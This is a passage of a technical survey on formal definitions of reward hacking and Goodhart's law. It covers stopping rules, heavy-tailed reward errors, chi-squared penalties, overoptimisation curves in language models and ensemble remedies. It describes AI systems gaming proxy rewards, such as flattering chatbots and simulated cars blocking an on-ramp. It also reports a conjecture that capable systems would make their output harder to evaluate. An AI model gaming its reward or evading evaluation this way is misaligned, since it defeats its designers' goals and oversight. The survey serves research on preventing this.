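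They trained on each proxy at increasing levels of optimisation, by reducing either the weight on an entropy bonus or the temperature of a Boltzmann-rational policy. They scaled the true value so that the worst policy scored 0 and the best 1. They measured the drop as the highest true value at any level of optimisation minus the true value at full optimisation. In the chatbot example, this drop would be 0.08.

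The true value dropped in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. This counts drops of any size, and most were probably minor. In their 2023 preprint, Karwowski and colleagues report follow-up runs on random MDPs that varied only the discount factor. The fitted average drop, including runs with no drop, rose from 0.3% of the range for the most short-sighted agents to 1% for the most far-sighted. Proxies at larger angles caused larger drops, but the angle explained only 8% of the variation. The 19.3% depends on the environments chosen and on proxies made by blending random rewards, so it isn't an estimate for real systems.

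### Stopping before the fall

The geometry also suggests when to stop training. The designer does not know the true reward, but may know that it lies within some angle θ of the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues prove that a step from policy A to policy B lowers the value of at least one reward within that angle exactly when

(J₁(B) − J₁(A)) / ‖η_B − η_A‖ < sin θ · ‖R₁‖

Here J₁ is the proxy value, η is the occupancy measure, and R₁ is the proxy reward minus the part that doesn't affect how policies compare. The left side is the gain in proxy value per unit of distance. The rule is to stop before the first step that satisfies the inequality. The paper's pseudocode has the inequality the wrong way round.

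In the chatbot example, dividing the slope of the second leg by the size of the proxy gives 0.45. With θ = 53°, sin θ is 0.8, which is above 0.45, so the rule stops training at the edge, where the true value peaks. With θ = 26°, sin θ is 0.44, which is just below 0.45, so training continues. Continuing is correct in this case because every reward within 26° of the proxy gives flattery a positive value.

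On a steepest-ascent path, the rule picks the policy with the best worst-case value over all rewards within θ. This caution has a cost when the proxy is better than the designer fears. If the chatbot's proxy were exactly right and the designer still used 53°, stopping at the edge would give up 0.125 of true value. In the experiments the rule prevented every drop, but it gave up a lot of true reward:

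| Environment | Average true reward lost by stopping early |
|---|---|
| Random MDPs | 10% |
| Trees | 20–21% |
| Grids with random rewards | 29–31% |
| Grids with a penalty-free path to the goal | 41% |
| Grids with a cliff | 44% |

The averages don't show how much the results differed between runs. In random MDPs the median loss was only about 0.1%, and in some runs stopping early increased the true reward. Among runs where full training caused a drop, the fitted line implies that stopping early helped only when the drop exceeded about 21% of the range. The rule therefore suits tasks in which any fall in true reward would be very harmful.

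The stopping rule also depends on the bound on the angle. If the true reward lies outside the bound, the policy may end up as bad as without the rule, and if the bound is too loose, training stops sooner than necessary. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of training data or from expert judgements. They also sketch a scheme that collects more information about the true reward whenever the rule would stop training, then continues with a better proxy and a tighter bound. If the bound keeps shrinking towards zero, this process reaches the best policy.

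The authors' LessWrong summary of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* drew objections to relying on the angle. John Wentworth argued that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation. Soviet factories rewarded for the number of nails they produced made tiny, useless ones, and at that point the proxy was not even roughly right. One of the paper's authors replied that the angle weights all states and actions equally, so two rewards that agree only on familiar behaviour may already be far apart by this measure, but conceded that many of the required quantities are "quite hard to approximate".

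Another commenter expected the rule to stop training too early to be useful. In a Mario game, an agent that gets points for moving right initially becomes more likely to fall into a pit, so a reward for falling into pits would rise, then drop once the agent learns to jump. To protect that reward, training would have to stop before the first obstacle. Someone pointed out in reply that a bound on the angle can exclude rewards so opposed to the proxy.

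### Rare but enormous errors

Goodhart effects can occur without an MDP. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) assumes only that the proxy value is the true value plus an error. It models optimisation as keeping the options with the highest proxy values and shrinking the share kept as optimisation increases. The outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer.

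Suppose true values are uniform between 0 and 1. The table compares two error distributions with the same average, 0.083. One is exponential, and the other follows a power law, in which the probability of an error above z is proportional to z^(−2.5).

| Share of options kept | True value with exponential errors | True value with power-law errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 53% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
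| 6.3% | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 1.1% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 0.085% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 0.0013% | 0.92 | 0.55 |

With exponential errors, each extra unit makes an error less likely by the same factor, however large the error already is. A good option therefore keeps the same advantage over a bad one at every high threshold, and the average true value of the selected options levels off. With power-law errors, this advantage disappears as the threshold rises. To score above 10, a worthless option (value 0) needs an error above 10 and a perfect option (value 1) needs an error above 9, but the smaller error is only 1.3 times as likely. At extreme thresholds, the average true value of the selected options therefore falls back to that of a random choice.

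If the true values have a heavier tail than the errors, the highest scores come mostly from good options, so the proxy remains reliable.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb is to keep at least a share √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the true value. With a correlation of 0.9, this means keeping at least about the top half, and narrowing the options to the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is rough. In the power-law column, the correlation is 0.97, which gives a minimum share of 26%, but the true value peaks when about 6% of the options remain.

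These results assume that errors are independent of true values. El-Mhamdi and Hoang drop this assumption and construct a case in which the true value falls without limit as optimisation increases, because the worst options have the heaviest error tails. They also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how easily users get addicted. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the proxy and the true value had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the best proxy score had a true value of 986, while the highest true value of any version was 56,539.

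Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependent errors further and classify outcomes by what happens to the true value in the limit:

- No Goodhart effect: the true value reaches its maximum, and the proxy remains informative.
- Benign: the true value reaches its maximum, although its correlation with the proxy among the selected options falls to zero.
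- Weak: the true value stays below some level short of its maximum.
- Strong: the true value falls to its minimum.

The 2024 paper uses "weak" for zero correlation among the selected options and "strong" for negative correlation, so it calls the power-law case strong. Under the newer definitions that case is weak, because the true value returns to its average rather than its minimum.

If true values and errors are jointly normal and the true values vary more, the effect is benign even when they are correlated. Majka and El-Mhamdi also give a strong case, in which large errors tend to accompany low true values. In that case, surprisingly, a lighter error tail makes the true value fall faster. In one version, the average true value above a high proxy threshold m is roughly m^(−(b − 1)), where a larger b means a lighter tail. At m = 10, this gives 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.0001 for b = 5.

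### Do the two explanations agree?

Under both explanations, a proxy can be a good guide to ordinary options but a bad guide to extreme ones, though the cause of the fall differs. The heavy-tail explanation extends the regressional mechanism to noise with rare, enormous values, while the bend in the polytope is closer to the extremal mechanism. In the chatbot example, the fall occurs because x has a limit. Heavy tails cannot be the cause, because the difference between proxy and true value is y, which never exceeds 1.

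Whether a proxy shows a Goodhart effect can depend on the optimisation method as well as on the proxy's errors. If we draw chatbot policies uniformly from the square and keep those with the highest proxy scores, their average true value rises from 0.25 to 0.5 and stays there as the selection gets stricter. On the same task, steepest ascent also ends at 0.5, but it first reaches 0.625.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) derives a related pattern, which it calls Goldilocks' law, from how much information the proxy carries about the true reward. If the proxy conveys only a limited number of bits, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe, but an agent with sufficiently limited capabilities can still improve on the present. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains the pattern less formally, as optimisation moving the model into regions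 where the proxy no longer tracks the true reward.

### Has anyone used the geometry?

Later papers seem mostly to cite the geometric result in passing. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) describes the work as an empirical study of a particular machine-learning system, a description that omits the theorems. The philosophy paper *Against Proxy* cites it as a reference for reward hacking. Majka and El-Mhamdi's review of formal work on Goodhart's law in reinforcement learning does not discuss it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) bases its argument about general-purpose AI on the behaviour of tails instead.

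Some newer methods also use occupancy measures. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) keeps the policy's occupancy measure close to that of a base policy and does not need a bound on the angle. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains against a worst-case reward, as Karwowski and colleagues proposed, but adapts its convergence guarantees from work on reinforcement learning with general utilities.

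Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the angle for a real reward model. The angle would also be hard to interpret for a language model. If each answer is treated as a single action, the angle depends on how well the two rewards agree across all possible answers to each prompt, weighted equally. Almost all of these answers are meaningless strings, so the angle would mainly reflect how the reward model scores gibberish.

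## Which definitions of reward hacking fit language-model training?

Language-model training starts from a model, called the reference policy, that almost never writes gibberish, so weighting every possible answer equally makes little sense. Several later papers therefore judge a proxy by how well it works on the answers the reference policy gives. Some also compare the trained model with the reference policy to decide whether training has made things worse.

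### Proxies that work on ordinary behaviour

Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan of Berkeley proposed a definition of this kind in *Correlated Proxies*, published at ICLR in 2025. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy scores lower on the true reward than the reference policy does.

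The correlation requirement excludes rewards that are unrelated or opposed to the designers' aims. Maximising the negative of the true reward, for example, would make things worse, but people wouldn't normally call that hacking a proxy. The reference policy sets a threshold, so a mediocre result that improves on that policy doesn't count as hacking.

Laidlaw and colleagues consider the 2022 definition too restrictive because, on the set of all policies, it counts a proxy as unhackable only if the proxy is equivalent to the true reward. The earlier three-action example (true rewards 0, 1 and 2, proxy rewards 0, 0 and 1) is therefore hackable under that definition. If the reference policy picks an action at random, the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.87. Maximising the proxy then raises the expected true reward from 1 to 2, so the newer definition does not count this as reward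 hacking.

In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars help regulate highway traffic. The true reward depends on everyone's commute time, and the proxy depends on average speed. When the cars drive as people do, the two rewards rise and fall together. When the researchers train the cars on the proxy alone, the cars block an on-ramp, which speeds up traffic on the highway while the drivers on the ramp wait indefinitely.

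### Where the chi-squared penalty comes from

Laidlaw and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the true value of any new policy. The bound uses rescaled versions of the true reward, Z, and the proxy, Z̃, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The difference Z̃ − rZ is the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't account for, and its variance under the reference policy is 1 − r².

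A new policy π visits states and actions in different proportions. Let μ be the occupancy measure, scaled to add up to 1. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the change from μ_ref to μ_π can raise the average of Z̃ − rZ by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = Σ (μ_π − μ_ref)² / μ_ref

Rearranging gives the bound, with both gains measured in standard deviations:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ]

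Nobody can observe the left side during training, but designers who know r can estimate the right side and maximise it.

Suppose a chatbot's reference policy gives good answers 49.5% of the time, poor answers 49.5% of the time, and an impressive but empty answer 1% of the time. Their true values are 1, 0 and 0, and the reward model scores them 1, 0 and 3. The correlation between true value and score is 0.85.

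| Policy | Proxy gain | χ² | KL divergence | Lower bound on true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always good | 0.85 | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 1.01 |
| Always empty | 4.45 | 99 | 4.61 | −1.02 | −0.99 |

The empty answer's χ² is 97 times as large as the good answer's, but its KL divergence is less than seven times as large. As a result, the policy that maximises the bound gives good answers 89% of the time and empty ones 11%, for a true value of 0.89. With a KL penalty, no β gets the true value above 0.66, because any β small enough to eliminate the poor answers also makes the empty one common.

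The bound uses χ² divergence because a correlation limits the variance of the proxy's errors, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality relates variance to χ². A comparable bound based on KL divergence would require the average of an exponential of the errors to be finite, which is a much stronger condition.

The penalty also compares occupancies, whereas the usual KL penalty compares action choices. This difference can matter a great deal in long tasks. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and an agent has a 1% chance of permanently leaving a safe state at each step. It spends about half of its discounted time in that state. If the chance of leaving rises to 2%, the share falls to about a third, although the KL divergence between the two policies in that state is only 0.004. Laidlaw and colleagues use environments of this kind to prove that, for every penalty on the average divergence between action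 choices, there is a case in which a policy improves the penalised objective but has a lower true value than the reference policy.

The two comparisons give the same result for a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, because each answer is a single action. With KL divergence, they also give the same result if each token (a word or part of a word) counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the difference to matter for models that hold long conversations or use tools.

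### What the experiments found

They tested the penalties in five environments, including traffic. In a simulated epidemic, the agent set lockdown rules, and the proxy left out political costs. In a simulation of diabetes patients, it chose insulin doses, and the proxy prioritized saving money. In a small grid world, a robot watered tomatoes, and the proxy also rewarded it for standing in a sprinkler that made every plant look watered. In the language-model test, a large reward model provided the true reward and a smaller one provided the proxy.

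The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with each penalty at its best strength. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Epidemic | Insulin | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
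| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| χ² penalty on state-action occupancies | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as on actions | 9.17 |

Training without a penalty produced reward hacking in every environment. The evidence for comparing occupancies rather than actions is strong, especially in the insulin task, where penalties on actions brought no improvement over the reference policy. The evidence for chi-squared over KL in language models is weaker, because the advantage was only 0.13 and the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27. In the epidemic task, the best result, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on state occupancies.

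The bound applies only to policies that take only actions the reference policy sometimes takes. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct environments in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero, so a designer who relied on the bound would have no reason to change the reference policy.

The follow-up *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, by Liu, Sun and Zheng, objects that the original experiments chose the penalty strength by looking at the true reward, which designers can't do. It derives a tighter bound:

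true gain ≥ r · (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

In the chatbot example, this raises the guarantee for good answers from 0.37 to 0.43 and gives exactly −0.99 for the empty answer. Liu and colleagues choose the r that gives the best worst-case return, but they concede that there is no principled way to select it. They also found that the original algorithm still let policies do things the reference policy never did, because the network that estimated the ratio of the two occupancies had too little training. Training it longer reduced the problem.

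### Unlimited proxy reward at almost no KL cost

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (*Catastrophic Goodhart*, NeurIPS 2024) study how rare but enormous reward errors affect training with a KL penalty. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then no matter how high the proxy-reward target or how small the KL limit, some policy exceeds the target and stays within the limit. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential.

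The proof constructs a policy that copies the reference policy except that it makes rewards above a threshold t more likely, raising their probability to c/t for some constant c. Suppose the reward model's error exceeds z with probability 1/z³, for z of 1 or more, and let c be 10:

| Threshold t | Probability of a larger error, reference policy | Probability, new policy | Rise in average error | KL divergence | χ² |
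|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 10⁵ |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.01% | 15 | 0.002 | 10⁷ |
| 10 million | 10⁻²¹ | 0.0001% | 15 | 0.00003 | 10⁹ |

Errors above t average 1.5t, so making them occur with probability 10/t adds 15 to the average proxy reward at every threshold. The KL divergence is roughly (10/t) · ln(10t²), which shrinks towards zero as t rises because the logarithm grows more slowly than t. Replacing the 10 with 1,000 would raise the gain to 1,500, and the KL divergence would still shrink towards zero. The usual objective, proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence, therefore has no maximum for any β. The new policy gives the same answers as the reference policy almost all the time, so its average true value hardly changes unless true values are also heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

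If errors instead follow an exponential distribution, so that the probability of exceeding z is e⁻ᶻ, raising the average error by 10 with the same construction requires a KL divergence of about 10, and a higher threshold does not reduce it. For light-tailed rewards in general, they prove that a limit on KL divergence also limits the average reward.

The last column of the table connects this result to the chi-squared penalty. By Cauchy-Schwarz, the rise in the average error is at most √(variance · χ²). The variance in this example is 0.75, so a rise of 15 requires a χ² of at least 300, and the χ² in this construction is far larger. A chi-squared penalty would therefore deter these policies. The penalty would fail for errors with infinite variance, but then the correlation that Laidlaw and colleagues rely on doesn't exist either.

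Kwa and colleagues also give a positive result for light-tailed errors that are independent of the true value. If the proxy is the true value V plus an error X, the best KL-penalised policy reweights each answer by exp(proxy/β), which equals exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). When V and X are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of true values, so training improves V as if there were no errors. If V has a standard normal distribution, for example, its average rises from 0 to 1/β. Kwa and colleagues state the theorem for all light tails, but it needs tails thinner than exponential. With the exponential errors above and β below 1, the objective again has no maximum.

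### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models, Starling 7B and one based on Pythia 1.4B, to each score 30,000 sequences of random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat version of Llama 7B. The Pythia-based model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for Llama's texts looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens were light-tailed.

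Sampling rarely finds extreme cases, so they also searched for high-scoring texts with a method that others had developed to circumvent chatbots' safety training. The best text they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require 13 units of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only 0.026. With the same KL divergence, a policy could raise the reward much more by favouring Llama's better-scoring answers.

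This evidence covers two fairly small models, and the search could explore only a tiny fraction of possible texts. Light-tailed scores also don't strictly imply light-tailed errors, though exceptions would be unusual. A reward model with a bounded score can't have heavy tails, so designers could prevent catastrophic Goodhart by clipping the score. But clipping is a problem where extreme outcomes matter. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would get the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

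If reward models have light tails, something else must explain why Gao and colleagues saw true performance fall. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors depend on the true value. In their example, V is standard normal and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, but is zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every V, yet nearly all the highest scores belong to answers with V below 1, so stricter selection can't push the average true value past that level. (They give the limit as 0, but it is 1.)

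They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), recent training runs sometimes omit the penalty.

The negative theorem proves that bad policies exist but does not show that training would produce them. In the second row of the table, the reference policy makes the relevant errors once in 10¹⁵ answers, so a model that learns from its own samples would almost never sample one. Kwa and colleagues accept that the outcome depends on the training process. They expect trouble mainly when developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed target, because the model can then gain more by making its rare errors more extreme than by improving its usual answers.

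### Low average error, high regret

Developers often judge a reward model by its average error on data like its training data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) explains that a low error there guarantees little about the trained policy, because training changes which answers the policy gives.

Suppose a reference policy gives good and poor answers about equally often, with true values of 1 and 0, and the reward model scores both correctly. The policy also gives a worthless answer once in 10,000 times, which has a true value of 0 but which the reward model scores as 2. The reward model's average error is 0.0002. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the mean squared error is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, the correlation between the score and the true reward is at least 1 − ε, or 0.998 here. Yet the policy that maximises the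 score always gives the worthless answer. Its average true value is 0, compared with 0.5 for the reference policy and 1 for the best policy, so it has the highest possible regret.

Good coverage rules this out. If every answer has probability at least p in the data and the average error is ε, no single error exceeds ε/p, so the regret is at most 2ε/p. In the example this limit is 4, which is useless, and guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 would require an average error below 0.000005. For long texts, p is so small that no realistic amount of data would help. A less demanding condition is that neither the trained policy nor the best policy makes any answer more than C times as likely as it is in the data, which limits regret to 2Cε.

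A KL penalty helps only if it is strong enough for the errors in the reward. In the example, as the penalty weakens, the true value rises from 0.73 at β = 1 to 0.96 at β = 0.2, then drops to 0.19 at β = 0.1, well below the reference policy. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that this rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of methods that use a reward model to choose among answers without further training. These include best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The paper proposes a remedy called hedging, which limits the strength of selection so that the true value does not start to fall.

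No fixed β is safe against every reward model with a low average error. An answer with probability p can dominate the trained model's output once the reward model overrates it by somewhat more than β · ln(1/p), and that error adds about p · β · ln(1/p) to the average. At β = 1, an answer with a probability of one in a billion needs to be overrated by a little over 21 points, which adds about 0.00000002 to the average.

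Limiting the range of scores restores a guarantee. If all scores lie within a range of width w, the penalised policy can't make any answer more than exp(w/β) times as likely as before. Its true value is therefore at most ε · (1 + exp(w/β)) below the reference policy's. With w = 2 and an average error ε of 0.0002, the loss is at most 0.002 at β = 1. At β = 0.1 the bound is about 97,000, which is too large to be useful.

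### Reward hacking as misplaced effort

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) uses a model from economics that has no reference policy. Holmström and Milgrom proved in 1991 that workers with several tasks shift their effort towards the ones their employer can measure. Wang and Huang treat an AI system as the worker. It divides limited effort among N qualities of its output, and effort on each has diminishing returns. The evaluation covers only K of these qualities. A parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far the system follows the evaluation instead of the designers' real priorities. In the system's decisions, a quality with true weight w counts for (1 − λ)w, plus λr if the evaluation covers it with reward weight r.

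They prove that the system puts too little effort into unevaluated qualities and that the total true value falls short of the best possible. Suppose a chatbot has 100 units of effort to divide between accuracy and fluency, which matter equally, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. If the evaluation covers only fluency, with a reward weight of 1, and λ is 0.5, the chatbot spends 80 units on fluency and 20 on accuracy. The total value is 13.4, while the best possible is 14.1.

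Wang and Huang say this result follows from assumptions that nobody in alignment would deny, mainly that evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality. The proof also requires a stronger assumption, that the evaluation ignores some qualities completely. Having fewer dimensions isn't enough, because a single score equal to the designers' true objective has only one dimension, and maximising it would produce the ideal allocation.

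They then argue that tools make reward hacking worse without limit. Each pair of tools can interact, so the number of qualities grows with the square of the number of tools, while budgets for evaluation usually grow more slowly. It does follow that the share of qualities covered falls towards zero. The claim about severity does not follow, even in their own model. In the table, a fifth of all pairs of tools interact, the evaluation covers one quality per tool, and the other assumptions are the same as in the chatbot example:

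| Tools | Qualities | Share evaluated | Value lost compared with the best allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 53% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 1,090 | 9% | 3.3% |
| 1,000 | 100,900 | 1% | 0.5% |

The loss shrinks because the system neglects all unevaluated qualities in the same proportion, so it misallocates little effort when almost nothing is evaluated. Tools could still make hacking worse if they also increased λ or the rewards for the few evaluated qualities, but the proof doesn't show this.

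The paper's index for each quality is more useful. It divides the quality's weight in the system's decisions by its true weight. If the index for pleasing the user is above 1, the model predicts flattery. Developers can calculate the reward model's part of this index before deployment, though they need to estimate λ and the true weights. Wang and Huang also conjecture, without a complete proof, that a sufficiently capable system would start working to make its output harder to evaluate.

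### Comparing the definitions

| Approach | Policies considered | Standard of comparison | What designers must know | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skalse and colleagues (2022) | Any chosen set | Every other policy in the set | How the true reward ranks the policies | If the pair is unhackable, raising the proxy never lowers true value |
| *Correlated Proxies* | Those that do only what the reference policy sometimes does | The reference policy | The correlation r | True value is no lower than the reference policy's if the bound is zero or more |
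| Kwa and colleagues | All, with a KL penalty | The reference policy | The tails of the errors, and whether errors are independent of true value | With thin tails and independence, a weaker penalty raises true value |
| Average error and coverage | The policy that maximises the learned reward | The best policy | The average error ε and the coverage C | Regret is at most 2Cε |
| Wang and Huang | Ways of dividing effort | The best allocation | The true weights, the reward weights and λ | Nothing; it predicts which qualities suffer |

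The main objections to the 2022 definition are that it counts tiny and improbable reversals and that almost every proxy fails it. Laidlaw and colleagues answer these objections by considering only the policy that training produces and comparing it with the policy that training started from, called the reference policy. Their definition therefore depends on the quality of the reference policy. If that policy is poor, a trained model can miss most of the value it could have achieved and still not count as a reward hacker.

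Kwa and colleagues' negative theorem, like the 2022 result, proves only that a harmful change exists. The coverage bound measures how much value is lost, whereas the 2022 definition gives only a yes-or-no answer. Wang and Huang's standard is as strict as the 2022 definition because it counts any departure from the ideal allocation as reward hacking, even if the system has improved on every quality since training began.

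## What did experiments on language models take from the formal definitions?

In autumn 2022, around the time Skalse and colleagues published their definition of reward hacking, three OpenAI researchers measured how true performance rose and then fell in language models. Later experimenters copied the OpenAI study's design more than they used the definition.

### A reward model in place of people

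Experimenters need to know the true quality of many answers to find out when optimisation starts to do harm, and human judgements are expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, called the gold model, as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers held back a tenth of these labels for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

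They optimised in two ways: by best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, and by reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The curves they fitted are

best-of-n: gold score = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (α − β · log d)

with separate values of α and β for each method. Here α describes the early gains and β the growing damage. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the reinforcement-learning curve at d = exp(α/β − 1). Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n. The gold score then peaks at 1.25 when the KL divergence is 6.25, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. It falls back to its starting level at a divergence of 25, which would take about 200 billion answers per prompt.

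Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula can't hold near the starting policy, because its slope is infinite there.

Larger proxies did less damage. In reinforcement learning, α was the same for every proxy size, but β was smaller for larger proxies. A small change in β moves the peak gold score a long way. With α = 0.5, reducing β from 0.15 to 0.125 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 106 to 403 and raises the gold score there from 1.5 to 2.5.

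More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The effect of data on α and β followed no clear pattern. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. The researchers warn that the result for the KL penalty may depend on their training settings.

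### What the curves owe to theory

Gao and colleagues cite the 2022 definition once, in a list of theoretical models of Goodhart's law. They make real use of Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the expected gold score is a straight line in the proxy score:

expected gold = average gold + (proxy − average proxy) · Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

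This line always slopes upwards, so regressional error of this kind can explain why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but not why it falls. The researchers therefore link the regressional mechanism to α and attribute β mainly to the extremal mechanism, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. The link to α rests on a proof, but the explanation of β is a plausible interpretation that they did not test, and they allow that noise with a different distribution could also cause the fall.

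They cite Armstrong and Mindermann for a limitation of the whole design. The experiment cannot measure the harm done when real labels differ from what people want, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition.

The 2022 definition applies to the fitted curves but adds little. Any two policies beyond the peak form a misordered pair, because the one with the higher proxy score has the lower gold score. The definition doesn't predict where the peak will be, which is what a developer needs to know. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, a policy is reward hacking only if it performs worse than the reference policy. In the best-of-n example, true performance starts to fall at a KL divergence of 6.25 but doesn't drop below the reference policy's until 25. Between those points, the model is overoptimised but not reward hacking in their sense.

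### Ensembles and direct alignment

One response to overoptimisation was to train several reward models and distrust any answer on which they disagree. Suppose three reward models give a good answer scores of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and an empty answer scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 3.0. The empty answer has the higher average, 1.2 against 1.0, but the good answer has the higher minimum, 0.9 against 0.2. Training a policy on the minimum therefore favours the good answer. This works only if the reward models make different mistakes, and models trained on the same comparisons may make the same ones.

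Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, cite two tests of ensembles. According to the papers' titles, ensembles help mitigate overoptimisation (Coste and colleagues) but do not eliminate reward hacking (Eisenstein and colleagues). David Krueger co-authored both the Coste paper and the 2022 definition of reward hacking, but the ensemble method needs only a measure of disagreement, not a definition of hacking.

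*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) applies a similar idea outside language models. The method gives a reward less weight when the value estimates in an ensemble disagree or when simulated annotators disagree. It cut hacking incidents by up to 93.6% in tests on grid worlds and simulated robots.

Another response was to drop the reward model and adjust the language model using the human comparisons themselves, as direct alignment algorithms do. This leaves no separate proxy score to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that performance still rises and then falls. The experiments used GPT-4's judgements of which answer was better in place of a gold score. The reinforcement-learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates too, with half the typical error of a quadratic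 curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate, but did not remove overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

Experiments on direct methods adopted a fitted curve. The 2022 definition is harder to apply to these methods because it compares two reward functions, and direct methods have no explicit proxy reward. Researchers can reconstruct an implicit reward from the trained model's probabilities, but they don't need it to fit the curve.

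### How much data supports how much optimisation

Aouad and colleagues filled the main gap in the 2022 experiments, the effect of the amount of data, with a theorem and a larger test. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A share p of the answers is relevant to any given prompt. If training uses M comparisons and the policy stays within a KL divergence of K, the average gain in true reward is at most

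σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The part with K holds because a policy that stays close to the reference policy cannot concentrate on very rare, very good answers. The part with M follows from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the data contain no information about the rest. The policy can't do better than pick the best of those 2pM, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of 2pM.

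If p is 0.001 and M is 300,000, the data limit the gain to 3.6σ, however far the policy moves. Ten times as many comparisons raise the limit to 4.2σ. Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons that comes within a constant factor of the bound, and they recommend a KL budget that grows with log(pM).

The test used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. It recorded the highest gold score reached with each proxy. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that score, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than the predicted form, √(log M). The advantage of √(log M) was clearer for the larger proxies with noiseless labels. The experiment therefore shows that returns to data diminish very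 quickly, but gives weaker support to the exact formula.

The theorem also doesn't explain why the gold score falls. The proxy in the construction is the average true reward given the comparisons, and maximising that can never lower true reward on average. Under this model, raising the KL budget beyond what the data support would bring no benefit but do no harm. The fall must come from proxies that are poorly inferred from their data, as real reward models are.

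The paper cites formal work on reward hacking in its literature review, but its proof relies on an inequality from information theory. The most similar paper is *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, which also models optimisation as a choice among random outcomes.

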